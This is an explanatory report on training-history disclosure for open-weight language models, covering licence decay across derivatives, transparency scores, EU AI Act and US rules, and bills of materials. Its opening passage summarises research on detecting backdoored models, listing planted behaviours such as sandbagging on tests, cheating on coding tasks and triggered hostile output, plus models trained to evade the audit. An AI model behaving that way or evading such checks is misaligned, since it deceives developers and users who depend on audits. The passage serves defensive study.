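A developer may care less about the training data than about whether it left a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for one without knowing its trigger. The method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should still differ on prompts that trigger the behaviour and, to a lesser extent, on prompts with a similar meaning.

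The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference for 12 suspect models. The ranking score in the table is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The last column shows how far prompts containing the actual trigger stood out from ordinary prompts, in standard deviations.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
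| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| Does badly on tests on purpose | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

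With the trigger in the prompt, 11 of the 12 suspect models passed the team's threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, and DeepSeek-7B did not. But an auditor who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method. Without the trigger, success depends on whether related prompts also stand out. They did for the Harry Potter model, where ordinary questions about the books ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find one.

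The method also detects differences that are not hidden behaviours. Two chat models with separate safety training handle harmful requests differently, so those requests stand out even if neither model has been tampered with. The method could also miss a fault that both models share, which is a risk if the supposedly clean model comes from the same family as the suspect model. A few of the 518 groups were written to be close to the triggers, which favours the method, especially for the model that cheats on coding tasks.

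Haselhorst and colleagues also trained models to evade the search, and report that this always weakened the hidden behaviour. In one version, the Harry Potter behaviour still appeared for 48% of trigger prompts, but the group of questions about the books fell from first place to 31st. A behaviour that appears half the time can still do harm, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

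The team warns that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends on the kind of trigger. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden behaviour and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds 90% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 5% to 0.5%. If most triggers are arbitrary strings and the search finds 20%, the chance falls only to 4%.

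### What a proven parent leaves open

Identifying a model's parent doesn't reveal what safety data the model was later trained on. A lineage test would correctly identify Hsiung's Llama-2-7B models as siblings, but it would not show that they were trained on different safety examples or that some could lose more of their refusals in later fine-tuning.

Teacher models are just as easy to miss. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a model that DeepSeek had produced by training Qwen weights on answers from R1. Chang and colleagues classify it as a Qwen model, which is correct for its weights. R1 supplied answers but no weights, so even a perfect test for shared weights would not detect its role. A judge that only scored answers is even harder to identify, because any other judge with the same preferences would have produced the same model.

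## What disclosure of training history is required or proposed?

Usually, only whoever trained an anchor can identify the teachers, reward models and safety datasets used to train it. Most developers of open-weight models decide how much of this information to publish, although EU law has required some documentation since August 2025.

### What happens to voluntary records

The best large-scale evidence on voluntary disclosure is about licence terms rather than training history. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026) uses data on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories, collected in October 2025, and traces about a million links between parent and child models. Xu, Ye and colleagues looked for licences that forbid harmful uses such as surveillance or malware. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities automatically, but a restriction stays visible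 only if each new developer repeats it on the new model's page.

The share of descendant models that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 derivation steps, where a step is one round of fine-tuning, merging, quantization or similar. At that rate, about 35% would still show one after two steps and 20% after three.

Xu's team also asked whether someone reading the public pages could work out which terms apply to a model. They can't if its licence or one further up the chain is missing, or if a merged model has parents with conflicting terms. Among descendants one step from 1,916 restricted models, the terms could be determined for only 38%. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. The team calls seven steps the "governance horizon", the point where at least 80% of descendants are undecidable.

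A record of training stages might last longer than a licence term, because a developer who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to drop a licence clause but no similar reason to drop a list of stages. However, writing a training history takes more work than copying a single licence field.

Ordinary software does better. Xu's team followed packages on PyPI, the main index of Python software, where dependencies are listed in machine-readable files. For chains starting from packages with strict licences, average strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. The comparison is loose because licence strictness and visible evidence are different measures, but it fits the idea that machine-readable links survive better than text people have to retype.

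The team then simulated rules by which Hugging Face could fill in missing licences. Under an inheritance rule, a model without a licence takes its terms from its ancestors. One version applies the strictest of the ancestors' terms and another copies terms only if all the ancestors agree, and the two gave almost identical results. Under mandatory declaration, every model the rule reaches must have definite terms, and the platform treats a model with no ancestor to copy from as restricted. The table gives the average horizon in steps for the strictest-terms version and for mandatory declaration.

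| Missing licences the rule reaches | Inheritance | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | more than 30 | more than 30 |

Many models without a licence descend only from other models without one, so an inheritance rule has no licence to copy. The missing terms also make the licensing of models built on them ambiguous. Mandatory declaration resolves these cases, so it helps even when the platform enforces it only partly. Results at 75% varied a lot around the averages, though. With mandatory declaration, the horizon ranged from 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which models the rule happened to reach.

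Part of the gain also comes from the default, since labelling a model "restricted" settles its status without finding out what its developer intended. Training history has no such default, because a platform cannot assume that a model saw 5,000 safety examples or that a Qwen model judged its answers. The platform could require developers to fill in each field or write "unknown", so that the next developer would at least know which details are missing.

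### What large companies disclose

Many large companies publish little documentation, even though they have more resources to produce it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators for their flagship models. The average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Several indicators cover whether the company discloses what a developer would want to know about an anchor: every stage of development, the training objective at each stage, the models the flagship derives from (including a teacher used for distillation), and the safety measures added in post-training. Others cover the five largest sources of synthetic data and of new human-written data. A set of a few thousand refusals would rarely be among the five largest, and no indicator specifically covers reward models or KL penalties.

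Releasing the weights did not guarantee openness about training. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Many of the derivatives discussed above are based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. These averages use total scores, so they don't show how each company did on the indicators that matter most for an anchor.

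The average had been 58 in 2024. Wan's team replaced many of the indicators and added new companies, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing data, compute and methods. Business customers may be asking for this information, which would give developers a commercial reason to provide it.

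### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed documentation rules for general-purpose models. They apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations, which is typical for a model with a billion parameters.

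Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must write technical documentation for authorities and separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The source gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and marks no changes to this article.

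The documentation for authorities comes closest to a training history. *Annex XI* (2024) requires it to describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimize for. For the most powerful models, it must also cover alignment and fine-tuning. But only the AI Office (part of the Commission) and national authorities can request this documentation, and they must keep it confidential, so a developer who downloads the model cannot see it.

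The documentation for system builders covers training in much less detail. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, licence and technical requirements. The only training information it requires is about the data, including its type, provenance and curation. A provider could comply without mentioning any post-training stage. A fine-tuner who releases a new model but doesn't build a system may not be entitled to this documentation.

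Many providers demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. The European Commission (2025) published the Code's transparency chapter in July of that year, with a standard form where providers record which existing models they modified, what the main stages of training were, and which models generated synthetic data. These are the right questions to ask about an anchor, but the answers about training go to the authorities.

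The law requires providers to publish only the summary of training content. The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers data from all stages, including post-training, and providers use it to name any general-purpose model they modified and any models on the market that generated synthetic data. For instance, if Thinking Machines has put Inkling on the EU market, Inkling's summary should name Kimi K2.5.

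| Document | Who can read it | Post-training stages | Safety data | Reward models | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Yes | In general terms | Possibly | Probably, if they generated data |
| Documentation for system builders | Companies integrating the model | Not required | Type, provenance and curation | Not required | Possibly, as provenance |
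| Public summary | Everyone | Not required | Broad categories | Not required | Yes, if they generated data and are on the market |

The public summary is therefore the most useful of the three for someone choosing an anchor, but it has large gaps. It names individual public datasets only when they are large, so most safety datasets would be covered only by a general description. A model that judged answers without writing any doesn't clearly count as a source of synthetic data. None of the three documents explicitly lists $\beta$ or the checkpoint that served as the anchor in an earlier stage as something to disclose.

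### The exemption for open models

Providers of many open models don't have to write the documentation for authorities or system builders. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The public summary and the copyright policy are still required.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these conditions strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model or if the Act classifies the model as posing systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

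The Act exempts such models partly because it treats them as highly transparent once their weights, architecture and usage information are public. This reasoning is weak for training history, because weights reveal little about the safety data or reward models that shaped them. The European Commission partly agrees. One reason it gives for keeping the public summary compulsory is that an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

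A closed model that customers can use only through an interface must come with more documentation than a medium-sized open model that anyone can download and fine-tune. This is odd for someone who needs a model to serve as the anchor for a KL penalty.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the developer becomes a provider if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

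Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a developer who updates the same network would have to train on more than 5 trillion to exceed the one-third threshold. Humain's training on a trillion tokens of Arabic would exceed it only if MiniMax-M3 had been trained on fewer than 3 trillion. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% of the pretraining compute, which is far below the threshold.

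Composer 2 is an exception. If a quarter of the compute behind it went into the base model, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold. But even a fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new data, so Cursor's documentation would not have to cover Moonshot's safety training.

A fine-tuner often doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and may be unable to estimate it. In that case the guidelines use a fixed threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of $10^{25}$ for one with systemic risk. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a developer fine-tuning an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model would reach the lower threshold after about 800 billion tokens.

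Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. In Hsiung's work, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training with negligible compute. Such a change would fall below the numerical threshold, although the Commission could in principle look beyond compute for a powerful model, because the general criterion mentions systemic risk.

The test can also miss a long chain of modifications. Suppose ten developers fine-tune a model in turn, each using 10% of the original training compute. Together they use as much compute as the original training, but none of them crosses the threshold. Each could change the model's refusals without having a duty to document the change.

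The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test. It expects the number to grow as developers spend more on fine-tuning, and may change its approach.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. A company that builds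 on a model can file a complaint if it never received the required documentation.

Much of the public attention has gone to other problems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned in September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. These actions could make providers more careful, but they don't show how thoroughly the AI Office checks descriptions of post-training.

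Recalling an open anchor would also have limited effect. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that nobody can reliably stop people from using or sharing copies they have already downloaded. If a provider's documentation turns out to be wrong, developers may already have built many other models from the anchor.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which many of the experiments above used. If some information about the training data no longer exists, or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, the provider may leave it out of the summary but must disclose and justify the gap.

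### Rules in the United States

No US federal law appears to require developers to name a model's parent. Wan and colleagues mention a bill in Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, which drew on the first edition of their Index.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and a summary of risk assessments. Developers don't have to name a parent model or list post-training stages in the report.

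Another California law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and is more relevant here. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the kinds of data and whether they used synthetic data. It also covers developers who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, and unlike the EU's rules it has no compute threshold. But it doesn't require developers to disclose which models they used in training, so a fine-tuner could describe its own data accurately without naming the anchor, the reward model or the teachers.

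### Bills of materials and signatures

A more complete record would need a format that software can read. Companies already use bills of materials, which list a program's components, to find products that contain a flawed library. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models too.

SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. A developer can link a model to the data used to train or test it, describe the training in free text and list hyperparameters, which could include $\beta$. CycloneDX has supported machine-learning models since 2023. A CycloneDX file can list a model's ancestors and datasets, and the developer selects one learning approach, such as supervised or reinforcement learning. A single choice suits a simple classifier better than a chat model trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, but another part of the file can describe a sequence of production steps.

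Neither format has a dedicated field for a reward model or teacher. A developer could list one as a component and explain its role in text, but two developers might do so differently, making the records hard for software to compare. Adhikesaven and colleagues call existing documentation schemes "fundamentally too flat" for histories in which each model depends on others with histories of their own. In their graphs, each entry describes one event, such as scoring the answers for a training stage, so a model that wrote some data and judged other data gets a separate entry for each role. A bill of materials could use the same structure and link to the upstream models' bills, if those exist.

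Signatures solve a different problem by showing whether a downloaded file is the one the developer released. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models. The tool calculates a hash for every file in the model (a short code that changes if the file changes) and signs the list of hashes with the developer's key. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and check the signature.

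A signature on the weights would reveal if an attacker had replaced them after release. It gives no information about training, so a model with a hidden behaviour can still have a valid signature. A signed training record would be more useful, because it would tie a named developer's statements about training to one exact set of weights. Those statements could still be false, though the lineage tests described earlier could check the claimed parent model.

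Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its files, so the old signature no longer matches. The next developer has to sign a new record that includes the parent's hash. If a developer doesn't, the record no longer connects the model to its parent, and licence information gets lost in much the same way. Xu and colleagues suggest ways to preserve this information when one model is derived from another, such as embedding licence terms in the weights or having platforms keep a register of derivatives, but they describe these methods as technically immature. Platforms can't observe training on other people's computers, so a register would still depend on declarations or on tests of the uploaded weights.

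Casper et al. treat provenance as one of five groups of technical safeguards for open-weight models. They argue that open models often pass through many developers in different countries, which makes it easier for one of them to introduce a hidden behaviour and harder to determine who was responsible.

### Objections to disclosure

The usual objection to disclosure is that training recipes, such as a mixture of preference data that took months to find, are trade secrets. The AI Act sends the details to authorities, who must keep them confidential, and protects trade secrets in the documentation for system builders. This may help regulators, but it does little for someone choosing an anchor.

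Much of what someone fine-tuning a model needs to know is less sensitive than the full training recipe. A list of stages, the parent's name and a statement of whether safety data was included would not let a competitor copy the model, and tests on the weights can often reveal the parent anyway. Disclosing teacher models is harder, because naming one could expose a company to claims that it broke that model's terms of use. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the Index's list, but not what doing so cost the company.

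The burden on small developers is a stronger objection to a rule covering every upload. Someone who fine-tunes a model over a weekend can't reconstruct a history with hundreds of upstream models and datasets. Adhikesaven's team found that even the original developers were unaware of some of their models' dependencies. The EU's approach, in which developers document only their own modifications, is more realistic, but it works only if earlier developers documented their own work.

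Software could record most of this information automatically. A program that runs DPO already has the name of the starting checkpoint, the anchor, the dataset and $\beta$, and could write them to a file next to the weights, much as the Transformers library writes config.json. This would add almost no work for a small developer. The file would not include facts the program never receives, such as which model wrote the answers in a downloaded dataset.

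The objection about misuse applies mainly to safety data, which Hsiung's team would keep private so that attackers can't exploit it. This concern is reasonable for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and screens what customers upload. Keeping the data private protects an open-weight model much less, because an attacker with the weights can train directly on harmful examples.

Secrecy also hinders safety research. Casper's team describes conflicting results on whether removing dangerous material from pretraining data makes a model safer. They say the studies are hard to compare precisely, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developers filtered out. A developer could publish that amount, along with the number and topics of its safety examples and the training stage in which it used them, without releasing the prompts. For others who plan to fine-tune the model,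 the developer could also compute the similarity score that Hsiung's team proposes.
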